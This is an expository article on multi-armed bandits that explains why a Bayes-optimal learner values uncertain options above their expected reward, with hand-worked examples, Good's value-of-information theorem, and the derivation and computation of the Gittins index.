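# Why Bayes-optimal learners value uncertain options above their expected reward

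## What does it mean to value an option above its expected reward?

A learner that repeatedly chooses among options of uncertain worth gets from each choice both a reward and evidence about the option it chose. The learner is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the highest expected total reward under its own beliefs, taking into account how it will use evidence it has not yet seen. Such a learner often picks an uncertain option over a safe one with a higher expected reward. The learning premium is the amount by which a guaranteed reward must exceed the uncertain option's expected reward for the learner to be indifferent between them.

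### The bandit problem

Suppose a doctor has two treatments for a disease. Long experience shows that the standard one works for half of all patients. The other is new. Patients arrive one at a time, and the doctor, who wants to cure as many as possible, sees each result before treating the next patient. Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, names two considerations that may conflict when treating the early patients: giving each the treatment that currently looks better, and giving each the treatment the doctor would learn more about. If the new treatment looks slightly worse, the standard one is the better choice for the current patient. But a doctor who always chooses this way never finds out whether the new treatment was better.

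This is a small bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Each option is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit"). An arm can be a drug, an advertisement, a research project or a road to work. Each arm has an average reward, which the learner may not know, and the learner can choose it as often as it likes. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described the problem using two coins of unknown bias. A player has a fixed number of tosses, earns a dollar for each head, and wants to maximize expected winnings.

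### What the learner believes

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over each arm's unknown average reward. As it sees data, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. Most of the literature uses one of two models.

The simpler one is for rewards that are either a success or a failure. The prior on the success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, interprets as successes and failures that the learner imagines having seen before the start. After s real successes and f real failures, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f), with mean (a + s)/(a + b + s + f). The conventional prior is Beta(1, 1), which is uniform over rates from 0 to 1 and gives a posterior mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Under this prior, an untried drug has an expected success rate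 of 1/2, and a drug with two successes and three failures has 3/7, or about 0.43.

For continuous rewards, the usual choice is a normal distribution for both the rewards and the prior. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) assumes that each reward is normally distributed around the arm's true mean with variance 1, and gives that mean a normal prior with mean ν and variance σ². After T rewards with average m, the posterior mean is wν + (1 − w)m, where w = 1/(1 + Tσ²), and the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + Tσ²). If the rewards have a different variance v, Tσ²/v replaces Tσ² in both formulas. With ν = 0, σ² = 1 and v = 1, four rewards averaging 1 raise the learner's estimate from 0 to 0.8 and reduce the variance from 1 to 0.2.

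These formulas contain two kinds of uncertainty that are important to distinguish. Prior width is the standard deviation of the prior on the arm's average reward, which is σ in the normal model and about 0.29 for the uniform prior on a success rate. Noise is the scatter of single rewards around that average. Suppose a learner knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Each coin has a one-half chance of landing heads on the next toss. The fair coin has noise but no prior width, so the learner learns nothing by tossing it. The other coin has no noise and the largest prior width a success rate can have, so a single toss reveals whether its success rate is 0 or 1.

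Real arms fall somewhere between the coins, and the normal model shows how the two quantities interact. Before pulling an arm, a learner can work out how far the first reward is likely to shift its estimate. With prior variance σ² and unit noise, the variance of that shift is σ⁴/(1 + σ²). Lattimore uses the fact that the variances of all the shifts, over infinitely many pulls, add up to σ². The prior variance is therefore the total amount there is to learn, and the noise determines how fast the learner learns it. The first reward delivers half of the total when σ = 1 and about one per cent when σ = 0.1.

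### How far ahead the learner looks

The learner also needs a rule for how much later rewards count. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the two common ones in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how machines learn from reward. Under a finite horizon, the learner adds up the rewards of a fixed number of rounds. Under discounting, there is no last round, but a reward t rounds ahead counts only γ to the power t as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. γ can be read as an interest rate or as the probability of surviving another step. Berry applies the second reading to patients, treating discounting as a trial that has the same chance, 1 − γ, of ending with each patient. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then acts as the trial's length, though Berry adds that it does not do so in every sense. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to roughly ten rounds and a γ of 0.99 to roughly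 a hundred. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, cover both rules by giving every round its own weight, so a finite horizon is a sequence of ones followed by zeros.

A learner with the shortest possible horizon, one round or γ = 0, is myopic. It updates its beliefs after each reward as other learners do, but it picks the arm with the highest expected reward in the current round, as though each patient were the only one in the trial.

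The Bayes-optimal learner plans over all the remaining rounds, taking into account every belief it might come to hold along the way. For small problems, a computer can calculate this plan exactly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a table with one entry for each record of pulls and payoffs the learner could have, which the computer fills in backwards from the last round. Jacko reports that a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory can store the optimal plan for two treatments and 1,440 patients. Many real trials have fewer patients than that, so researchers can compute what an optimal planner would do in problems of realistic size.

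### Where the problem came from

In 1933 William Thompson, a Yale biostatistician, posed the problem of choosing between two treatments for patients, in Bayesian form. Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, restated it in 1952 without a prior and judged each rule by its loss on the pair of coins where it does worst. Jacko traces the name "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who solved the case where one arm's rate is known and the horizon is finite, and proved several of the odd properties of optimal play. Richard Bellman treated a discounted version the same year. The general problem had a reputation for being hopeless. Peter Whittle, whom Jacko quotes, recalled a wartime joke that the Allies should drop it over Germany to waste the time of analysts there. John Gittins and David Jones made the breakthrough for discounted rewards and any number of arms,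 in a paper that, according to Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, they read at a meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published in 1974. Lattimore notes that Gittins seems not to have known that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had defined a similar index. Clinical trials remained the standard example, but hardly any had used the theory when *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* appeared in 2015. In 2019 Jacko described a growing number of trials with bandit-based designs, mainly in cancer.

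### The learning premium

We can measure how much a learner values an uncertain arm by offering it a second arm that pays a fixed, known amount every round. The learner tries the uncertain arm if the payment is very low and takes the payment if it is very high, so it is indifferent at some amount in between. The learning premium is that amount minus the uncertain arm's expected immediate reward.

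The learner may try the uncertain arm and later switch to the payment. Weber points out that the learner then has no reason to switch back, because it learns nothing more about the arm after leaving it. The test therefore measures how much the arm is worth to a learner who can stop trying it at any time. When the learner discounts future rewards, the indifference payment is the arm's Gittins index. The learning premium is the gap between this index and the expected immediate reward, which Gittins and Wang (1992) call the "learning component" in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*.

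Weber reproduces a table of these indices for success-or-failure arms at γ = 0.9. Three of its entries, with a uniform prior in each case, give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Record of the arm | Expected reward | Posterior standard deviation | Indifference payment | Learning premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 0.429 | 0.175 | 0.518 | 0.090 |
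| 6 successes, 7 failures | 0.467 | 0.125 | 0.514 | 0.048 |

An untried drug is worth as much to this learner as a sure cure rate of 70 per cent, although the learner expects it to cure only half. The other two rows are Weber's own example. The drug with thirteen results has the better expected success rate, and a myopic doctor would use it. The Bayes-optimal doctor uses the drug with five. (Weber quotes indices of 0.5163 and 0.5156 for the pair, which are the entries at the raw counts. The rows and columns of the table are Beta parameters, so the uniform prior's one imagined success and one imagined failure have to be included. The order of the two drugs is the same either way.)

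The margin between them is only 0.004, and a few more results could reverse it. But the premiums are substantial, and the less tested drug's premium of 0.09 is about a fifth of its expected reward.

### Risk, optimism and exploration bonuses

A Bayes-optimal learner is risk-neutral, even though it will sometimes pay more than the expected reward for an uncertain option. It maximises an expected sum, in which a second dollar counts exactly as much as the first. Jacko lists risk-averse versions of the bandit problem separately, as problems with a different objective. Someone who enjoys risk will pay more than 50 cents for a toss of a fair coin that pays a dollar on heads. A Bayes-optimal learner that knows the coin is fair will pay at most 50 cents, however many tosses remain. It also won't pay extra for an unknown coin on the last toss, whereas someone who enjoys risk still would.

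The learner doesn't need to overestimate an untested arm to choose it. In Weber's example, the learner puts the chance that the less tested drug cures the next patient at 0.429, would bet on the result at those odds, and chooses the drug anyway. A bad prior can make a learner overestimate an arm, but that error is in the expected reward itself, so it misleads a myopic learner too. In Berry's more extreme case, the best plan can keep using an experimental treatment through a run of failures of any given length, provided the trial is long enough and the prior allows some chance that the treatment beats the standard one. With a uniform prior, the expected success rate after ten straight failures is one in twelve, and continuing can still be the best plan if the trial is long enough.

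The premium is most easily confused with a bonus that a designer adds by hand. The best-known example is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. In Lattimore's form, it scores each arm by its average reward so far plus √(α log t / T), where t is the current round and T is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm, and picks the arm with the highest score. A learner using UCB favours little-tried arms much as a Bayes-optimal one does. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019), for very patient learners in the normal model, the Gittins index approaches an upper quantile of the prior on the arm's mean, which is a Bayesian form of the same bound. But the UCB bonus, unlike the premium, is there because a designer wrote it into the rule and chose the constant α, and its formula contains neither a prior nor a horizon. Lattimore observes that as the last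 round of a finite problem approaches, the finite-horizon version of the Gittins index falls back towards the arm's average reward so far, while the UCB score grows.

A learner that has sound beliefs, is indifferent to risk, and plans exactly can still prefer an uncertain option, even if its designer adds no bonus for uncertainty. Berry's problem of choosing between a standard and an experimental treatment meets all of these conditions, and the optimal plan can still begin with the treatment that has the lower expected success rate. The extra value placed on that treatment must therefore already be part of the expected total reward that the learner maximises.

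## Why does exact reward maximisation produce a premium?

Two rounds are enough to produce a learning premium. Boyce, Bruner and McKee give the smallest example, which can be worked entirely by hand.

### The two-round example

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, consider a learner choosing between a sure payment of p per round and an arm that pays 1 for a success and nothing for a failure. There are two rounds, and they count equally. The learner has a uniform prior on the arm's success rate, so it expects 1/2 from the first try.

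The calculation starts from the last round, when the learner has no further use for information. It simply takes the larger of p and the arm's expected reward. If it tried the arm in the first round, that expected reward is now 2/3 after a success or 1/3 after a failure. Before the first try, the learner gives each result a probability of 1/2. Trying the arm first is therefore worth

1/2 + 1/2 · max(2/3, p) + 1/2 · max(1/3, p).

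If the learner takes the payment first, it earns p and learns nothing, so its total is p + max(1/2, p). For payments between 1/2 and 2/3, this total is 2p, while trying the uncertain option first gives 5/6 + p/2. The two are equal at p = 5/9, so the learning premium is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18, or about 0.056. With a single round, the learner is indifferent at p = 1/2, so there is no premium.

At p = 5/9, trying the arm lowers the learner's expected reward in the first round by 1/18. If the arm succeeds, the learner stays with it and expects 2/3 in the second round, which is 1/9 more than the payment. If the arm fails, the learner takes the payment in the second round, as it would have if it had never tried the arm. The chance of success is one half, so the expected gain in the second round is 1/18, which equals the expected loss in the first.

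The same balance holds over longer horizons. At the indifference payment, the reward the learner gives up now equals the expected gain in all its later rewards from seeing one more result. That gain is the value of information, and the premium is the most reward that a reward maximiser would give up now to get it.

### Why the gain cannot be negative

After the first result, the learner's expected reward from the arm will be either 2/3 or 1/3, and the average of the two is the original 1/2. For any Bayesian learner and any observation, the posterior mean, averaged over the results the learner might see, equals the prior mean. This property makes the posterior mean a martingale.

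But after seeing a result, the learner can choose the larger of the posterior mean and the payment. With a payment of 5/9, its expected reward is 2/3 after a success and 5/9 after a failure, which averages 11/18. Without the result, the expected reward would be 10/18. A success raises it by 1/9, and a failure doesn't lower it because the learner can take the payment.

By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) shows why the value of a decision is convex when there are two possible states of the world. The expected utility of each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one state. The decision maker picks the action with the highest line at each probability,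 so the best attainable utility follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards.

The coin has either two heads or two tails, and q is the learner's probability that it has two heads. With one round left, the learner can choose the coin, which has expected reward q, or the alternative, which gives a reward of 1/2. The graph of the best choice's expected reward against q is therefore flat up to q = 1/2 and rises after that. At q = 1/2, the learner can expect 1/2. If it first sees one toss, q becomes 0 or 1, and the best choice is then worth 1/2 or 1, which averages to 3/4.

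The argument extends to any number of rounds if we compare whole plans. A plan fixes what the learner will choose after every record of results it could see. It has an expected total reward for each possible success rate θ, and its worth is the average of these totals over the learner's prior. A plan's worth is therefore linear in the prior, so under an even mixture of two priors, a plan is worth the average of what it is worth under each. In the two-round example, the plan "try the arm, and continue only after a success" is worth E[θ] + E[θ²] + (1 − E[θ])p. Under the uniform prior, E[θ] is 1/2 and E[θ²] is 1/3, which gives 5/6 + p/2 again. The optimal value is the highest worth that any plan achieves. Because it is a maximum of linear functions, it is convex in beliefs. The prior is the average of the posteriors that a result might produce, weighted by their probabilities, so by Jensen's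 inequality the learner expects at least as much reward from the remaining rounds if it sees a result first as if it doesn't.

Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proves that the best expected total reward is convex in each arm's prior mean, whatever non-negative weights the rounds carry. The result covers a broad family of reward distributions, including success-or-failure and normal ones. Yu also shows that the indifference payment is never below the prior mean. This is because, if the payment equals the prior mean, a learner that tries the arm in every round expects the same total as it would get from the payment, and the option of switching to the payment can only add to that.

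Yu's result on the indifference payment requires what Berry and Fristedt call a regular sequence of weights, in which the share of the remaining weight left after each round never rises from one round to the next. Finite horizons and ordinary discounting both qualify. Yu also proves that, under such weights, a learner that starts out indifferent will switch permanently to the payment if its first reward is below the prior mean.

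### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that making a free observation before choosing always gives an agent at least as much expected utility as choosing immediately. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof.

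The second round of our example is a small case of the theorem. With the payment at 5/9, each entry below is the probability of a first result multiplied by the reward the learner then expects from a choice.

| First result | Try the arm again | Take the payment | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6/18 | 5/18 | 6/18 |
| Failure | 3/18 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| Total | 9/18 | 10/18 | 11/18 |

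A learner that must choose before seeing the result picks one column and gets at most 10/18. A learner that chooses afterwards can pick the larger entry in each row and gets 11/18. Good's proof applies the same comparison to any number of results and choices. The largest entry in a row is at least as large as the entry in any particular column, so the largest entries add up to at least as much as any column. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes the two expected utilities as differing only in the order of summing and taking the maximum.

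The gain is zero if some single choice would be among the best after every possible result. Wang (2026) proves in *Revelation Control* that it is zero only in this case, and derives the exact gain when there are two choices. Here a success favours the arm by 1/9 and a failure favours the payment by 2/9. Weighted by their probabilities, these advantages are 1/18 and 2/18, and the value of information is the smaller one, 1/18. The learner would have taken the payment without seeing a result, so only results that favour the arm can improve its choice.

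Several people proved versions of the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched one in the 1920s, with a drawing of the convex curve, on two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in the archives in 1986. Torsell traces another to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931. Leonard Savage included one in his *Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

David Blackwell extended the comparison from some information versus none to more information versus less. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), one experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision problem, a statistician using it can match every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Blackwell proves that this is equivalent to every continuous convex function of the posterior having at least as high an average under the more informative experiment. Better information spreads the posteriors further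 apart. A third equivalent condition is that adding noise to the richer signal, which Tamuz calls garbling, can produce the poorer one. Whether this last equivalence held in general was still open in 1951. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Garbling the first result reduces the premium in the two-round example. If the learner sees only a report of that result, and the report is wrong a quarter of the time, a reported success raises the expected reward to 7/12 instead of 2/3, and a reported failure lowers it to 5/12 instead of 1/3. The indifference payment falls from 5/9 to 19/36, and the premium halves to 1/36.

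### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem, which concerns free observations, guarantees that what the learner finds out has a value of at least zero. Trying an arm usually means giving up some reward, though, so the learner should try it only if the information is worth at least as much as that reward.

Skyrms also assumes that the observation does not change the thing observed or the choices available afterwards. He illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also update by Bayes' rule, choose the best act afterwards, and know that it will do both. For example, a prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has a good reason to refuse free information.

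The premium can be negative if the learner expects to update wrongly. Suppose the learner in the two-round example knows it will read the first result backwards, and will therefore leave the arm after a success and keep it after a failure. It then tries the arm first only if the payment is below 1/3, so its premium is minus 1/6.

Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the agent cannot specify what it will observe, provided that its current probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

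Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility does not hold under every decision theory. Good assumed Savage's decision theory, in which the agent weighs the consequences of its acts by the probabilities of states that those acts do not influence. Evidential decision theory instead treats an act as evidence about the state. Skyrms's counterexample is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would not also take a second box, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. An evidential reasoner would turn down a free look into the closed box, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise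 to be represented by single probabilities, under the plausible existing decision rules for such agents. The Bayes-optimal learner has precise probabilities, and in a bandit problem its choices carry no evidence about the arms until it sees a reward, so neither exception affects the premium.

### What a positive premium needs

The premium is above zero only if later rounds count, the result can change a later choice, the learner is free to make that change, and choosing the option is the only way to get the information. Removing any one of these conditions from the two-round example brings the indifference payment back to 1/2. The table gives the totals for payments between 1/2 and 2/3.

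| Version of the example | Try the arm first | Take the payment first | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/6 + p/2 | 2p | 5/9 |
| Only one round counts | 1/2 | p | 1/2 |
| The learner never sees the first result | 1/2 + p | 2p | 1/2 |
| The first choice binds for both rounds | 1 | 2p | 1/2 |
| The learner sees the first result either way | 5/6 + p/2 | 1/3 + 3p/2 | 1/2 |

The first requirement can be partly met. If the second round counts half as much as the first, the premium falls from 0.056 to 0.033, and it shrinks to zero as the second round's weight does.

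Whether a result can change the learner's choice depends on the alternative as well as on the arm. A learner offered a payment of 0.7 per round takes it both times, because even a success would raise the arm's expected reward only to 2/3. Information about the arm is then worth nothing to the learner, although trying the arm would change its beliefs as much as it would at any other payment. The value of information is positive only for payments between 1/3 and 2/3. It peaks at 1/12 when the payment is 1/2, where the two options have the same expected reward before any trial.

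*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between learning something and learning something useful to an AI assistant, which asks the user a clarifying question only when the answer should improve the later result enough to justify asking. On a household planning benchmark, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The comparison also included an assistant that chose questions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, a measure that can favour questions whose answers have no bearing on the task.

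The premium requires that the learner can leave the arm after a failure and try it again after a success. Seeing a failure doesn't help a learner that has to try the arm again anyway. If the arm can be tried only once, as with Costello's match, the learner cannot make use of a success. It then compares 1/2 + p with 2p and is indifferent at p = 1/2, even though it sees the result and has another round to play.

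The last requirement fails when the learner gets the information whatever it does. In the game that Boyce and colleagues study, two players face the same arm and see each other's results, so each has a reason to let the other go first. If the other player is certain to try the arm in the first round, a learner that also tries it will have two results instead of one. At a payment of 1/2, the second result is worth nothing, because a success and a failure, in either order, bring the expected reward back to 1/2, which is no reason to switch. At slightly higher payments the second result has some value, but only a sixth of the expected reward the learner gives up by trying the arm. The learner's premium is therefore zero, although its prior is as wide as before and it has as many rounds to play. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same effect in their assistant. When users could easily correct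 a wrong answer, the assistant often concluded that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for the correction.

The learner may also get the information later without giving up any reward. If we add a round with weight 0 between the two, the weights are 1, 0 and 1. This sequence is not regular in the sense that Yu's result requires. The learner can take the payment in the first round, try the arm in the second, and use the result in the third. It is again indifferent at exactly 1/2, because it has no reason to give up reward in the first round for a result it can get in the second without giving up any.

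## How does the Gittins index compute the premium exactly?

The two-round calculation was short because the learner had one uncertain arm and one later choice to plan. A discounted learner has no last round to work backward from and may face many uncertain arms. Gittins solved this by calculating an index for each arm separately and always playing the arm with the highest index.

### Two forms of the index

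Suppose a casino charges a gambler a fixed amount λ for every play of an arm. The gambler has to play at least once and can stop for good at any time after that. Weber defines the fair charge as the most that the gambler would be willing to pay per play on these terms. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and the gambler stops after τ plays, the expected discounted profit is

E[(r₀ − λ) + γ(r₁ − λ) + … + γ^(τ−1)(r_(τ−1) − λ)].

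The fair charge is the largest λ at which some rule for stopping brings this to at least zero.

Moving the λ terms to the other side gives the second form. The profit is at least zero exactly when the expected discounted reward, divided by the expected discounted number of plays, is at least λ. The largest λ that some rule can support is therefore the largest value of that ratio:

G = max over stopping rules of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

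The numerator is discounted reward and the denominator is discounted time, so the index is the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve. It also equals the indifference payment, because a learner that plays the arm gives up the sure payment for that round, which reduces its reward by the same amount as a charge of that size.

A stopping rule may use only what the gambler has seen so far. Weber gives a counterexample from the statistician David Kendall, whose rule for perfect toast is to take it out seven seconds before it starts to smoke.

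### Three rounds by hand

Suppose an untried success-or-failure arm has a uniform prior, there are three rounds that count equally, and the charge λ is between 1/2 and 2/3. In the first form, the gambler works backward from the last round. After two successes, the arm's expected reward is 3/4, so the third play is worth 3/4 − λ. After one success and one failure, the expected reward is 1/2, less than the charge, so the gambler stops.

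Now go back one round. After a success on the first play, the gambler expects 2/3 − λ from the second play, and with probability 2/3 it will go on to a third. The two plays together are worth (2/3 − λ) + 2/3 · (3/4 − λ), which is 7/6 − 5λ/3. After a failure on the first play, the expected reward is 1/3, and even a success on the second would only bring it back to 1/2, so the gambler stops at once. The first play is therefore worth

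(1/2 − λ) + 1/2 · (7/6 − 5λ/3) = 13/12 − 11λ/6.

This is zero at λ = 13/22, or about 0.591. The premium is 1/11, or 0.091, compared with 0.056 for two rounds.

The second form gives the same number with less work. The best rule is to play until the first failure, for at most three plays. The gambler always makes the first play, makes the second with probability 1/2 and makes the third with probability 1/3, so the expected number of plays is 11/6. The expected reward is 1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 3/4 = 13/12. Dividing the expected reward by the expected number of plays gives 13/22. Limiting the same rule to two plays gives (5/6)/(3/2) = 5/9, the answer for two rounds. Always playing three times gives an average of only 1/2.

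With discounting and no last round, the candidate rules include some that might never stop. An untried arm has a 1/(k + 1) chance of succeeding on all of its first k plays, so playing until the first failure at γ = 0.9 gives a ratio of 1.732/2.558, or 0.677. Continuing after a first failure that follows at least two successes, and stopping at the second failure, raises the ratio to 0.693. The best rule allows more failures after longer runs of success, and its ratio is the index, 0.703. Weber describes this rule as stopping as soon as the arm's index falls below its starting value.

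An arm's index can exceed its immediate reward even when there is nothing to learn. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, work through an arm that moves among four known states at γ = 0.75. In one state it pays 16 and then moves, with probability 0.8, to a state that pays 30. Playing again only if the arm makes that move gives an index of (16 + 0.75 · 0.8 · 30)/(1 + 0.75 · 0.8) = 21.25. Another state pays 19 but has an index of 20.4, so an arm in the first state is the better one to play. The learner knows all the probabilities, so the first state's index exceeds its reward by 5.25 because the arm is likely to improve. An arm with a fixed but unknown success rate doesn't improve or deteriorate on average, because its posterior mean is a martingale. For such an arm, the whole gap between the index and the expected reward comes from learning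 and being able to act on what is learned.

### The index theorem

Gittins and Jones proved that a learner facing several arms maximises its expected discounted reward by always playing the arm with the highest index. Scully and Terenin (2025) state a stronger version in *The Gittins Index*, that a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index, breaking ties in any way.

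The theorem needs several things to be true of the problem:

- The arms are independent, so a result from one says nothing about another.
- The learner plays one arm at a time, and the arms it doesn't play stay exactly as they were.
- The learner's only choice about an arm is whether to play it. It cannot choose between different ways of playing it.
- Every round counts a constant fraction γ of the round before.

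The Gittins index greatly reduces the computation needed. Chakravorty and Mahajan point out that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten drugs and a hundred possible records for each, a planner that considers all the drugs together faces 100^10 joint states. The index needs ten separate calculations over a hundred records each, or just one if the drugs share the same prior.

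For example, at γ = 0.9, two untried drugs each have an index of 0.703, so a doctor following the rule can start with either. If the drug fails with the first patient, its index drops to 0.500 and the doctor switches to the other. If it cures the first patient, its index rises to 0.800 and the doctor uses it again. If it then fails with the second patient, its index drops to 0.635 and the doctor switches. But if it cures the first two patients and fails with the third, its index is 0.707, still above the other drug's 0.703, so the doctor stays with it.

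### Why playing the highest index is optimal

Gittins's original proof was an interchange argument, which compared the effect of swapping the order in which a learner plays the arms. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof without one, relying on little more than the example of a gambler and a casino.

With a single arm, the casino first sets the charge at the arm's index, so the gambler can just break even by playing until the index falls below the charge. The gambler would then rather stop, so the casino lowers the charge to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue. The casino does this every time the index reaches a new low, and it never raises the charge. Weber calls this the prevailing charge, which equals the lowest index the arm has had so far. For an untried arm at γ = 0.9, the prevailing charge is 0.703. After a success, the index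 rises to 0.800 but the charge stays at 0.703. If a failure follows, the charge drops to 0.635.

Now let the gambler play any of several arms, paying the prevailing charge of whichever arm it plays.

**No strategy makes an expected profit.** Each time an arm's charge drops, a new game begins on that arm, with the charge set so that no stopping rule can make an expected profit in it. Switching to other arms and coming back doesn't help, because a pause of k rounds multiplies all the later profits and losses on the arm by γ^k. In expectation, this is the same as quitting the arm for good with probability 1 − γ^k, which the gambler could already do. So under any strategy, the expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted total of the charges.

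This step relies on geometric discounting, because under any other weights a pause would change how much the arm's later rounds count relative to one another. It also relies on the arms being independent. If a second arm's results carried information about the first, the gambler could use them to decide when to return to the first arm, and might then profit at a charge that was fair for the first arm alone.

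**Always playing the arm with the highest charge maximizes the total discounted charge.** The charges on each arm never increase. In Weber's example, one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. A gambler who always plays the arm with the higher charge pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, so the largest charges come first, when discounting reduces them least. At γ = 0.9, paying 15 and then 10 comes to 24, while paying 10 and then 15 comes to 23.5.

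The proof relies here on idle arms not changing. The gambler can merge the sequences only if the next charge on an arm is the same no matter when the gambler reaches it. A finite horizon breaks this condition, because an idle arm becomes less valuable as the rounds run out. Niño-Mora's *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* therefore treats that problem as a "restless" bandit, in which arms can change while nobody plays them.

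**The index strategy breaks even.** A gambler that plays the arm with the highest index keeps playing it at least until its charge drops, because until then the other arms don't change and its index is no lower than when the gambler chose it. A gambler breaks even on one arm by playing until its charge drops, so under the index strategy the expected reward equals the expected total of the charges.

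Any strategy earns at most the charges it pays, no strategy pays more in charges than the index strategy, and the index strategy earns all that it pays. So no strategy earns more than the index strategy. The charges are only a device for the proof, and the result holds without them because the rewards are the same whether or not the casino collects anything.

### Computing the index

The index is a maximum over all stopping rules, of which there are infinitely many. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, avoids searching through them by guessing the payment and checking whether the guess is too high. Write the arm's posterior as Beta(a, b), with mean m = a/(a + b), and let V(a, b) be the most that a learner can expect to gain from the arm over a sure payment of λ per round. Then

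V(a, b) = max{0, m − λ + γ[m · V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) · V(a, b + 1)]}.

The zero is for taking the payment from now on. The other entry is for playing the arm once, after which the learner has one more success or one more failure on the record. The procedure is:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for the index, and guess the λ halfway between them.
2. Choose a cut-off N. For every record that the arm could have after N more plays, assume that the learner will learn nothing further, so that V is the larger of 0 and (m − λ)/(1 − γ).
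3. Use the formula to fill in V for every record after N − 1 plays, then N − 2, and so on back to the arm's present record.
4. If V is above zero there, the guess was too low and becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit. Repeat until the limits are close enough.

In the three-round example, V at the start is 13/12 − 11λ/6 for charges near the answer. If the search starts with limits of 0.5 and 1, the guesses 0.75 and 0.625 are too high, 0.5625 is too low, and 0.59375 is too high. These four guesses narrow the interval to between 0.5625 and 0.59375, and 14 would narrow it to a width of less than 0.0001.

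With a cut-off of 200 plays, each guess requires 20,301 values of V. Edwards computed the indices of 5,151 records to an accuracy of 0.0001 in just over four minutes on one processor. The cut-off introduces little error. If the payment is the better choice after N plays, the assumption in step 2 is exactly right. If the arm is better, the learner already has a good estimate of its rate, and the discounted value of learning more is small. Small errors in the index also matter little, because they change the learner's choice only when two arms have nearly the same index, and then the wrong choice loses little expected reward.

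Continuous rewards are harder because the posterior mean can take any value, so the computer has to work on a grid. For normal rewards, adding a constant to the arm's mean adds the same constant to its index. Edwards therefore calculates the index once for a mean of zero and adds the arm's mean to the result.

*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) tabulates the index using a different method. After any result, the learner can either continue with the arm or reset it to its original record. The best strategy is to play until the best stopping time, reset, and repeat this forever, which earns the arm's index per discounted round. The paper's entries are totals, and multiplying them by 1 − γ converts them to payments per round. The table below gives the index for six records of an arm that began with a uniform prior, with the premium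 in brackets.

| Record of the arm | Expected reward | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.500 | 0.559 (0.059) | 0.621 (0.121) | 0.703 (0.203) |
| 1 failure | 0.333 | 0.376 (0.042) | 0.426 (0.092) | 0.500 (0.167) |
| 1 success | 0.667 | 0.706 (0.039) | 0.747 (0.080) | 0.800 (0.133) |
| 4 failures | 0.167 | 0.184 (0.017) | 0.207 (0.041) | 0.249 (0.082) |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.500 | 0.516 (0.016) | 0.536 (0.036) | 0.568 (0.068) |
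| 9 successes, 9 failures | 0.500 | 0.509 (0.009) | 0.519 (0.019) | 0.537 (0.037) |

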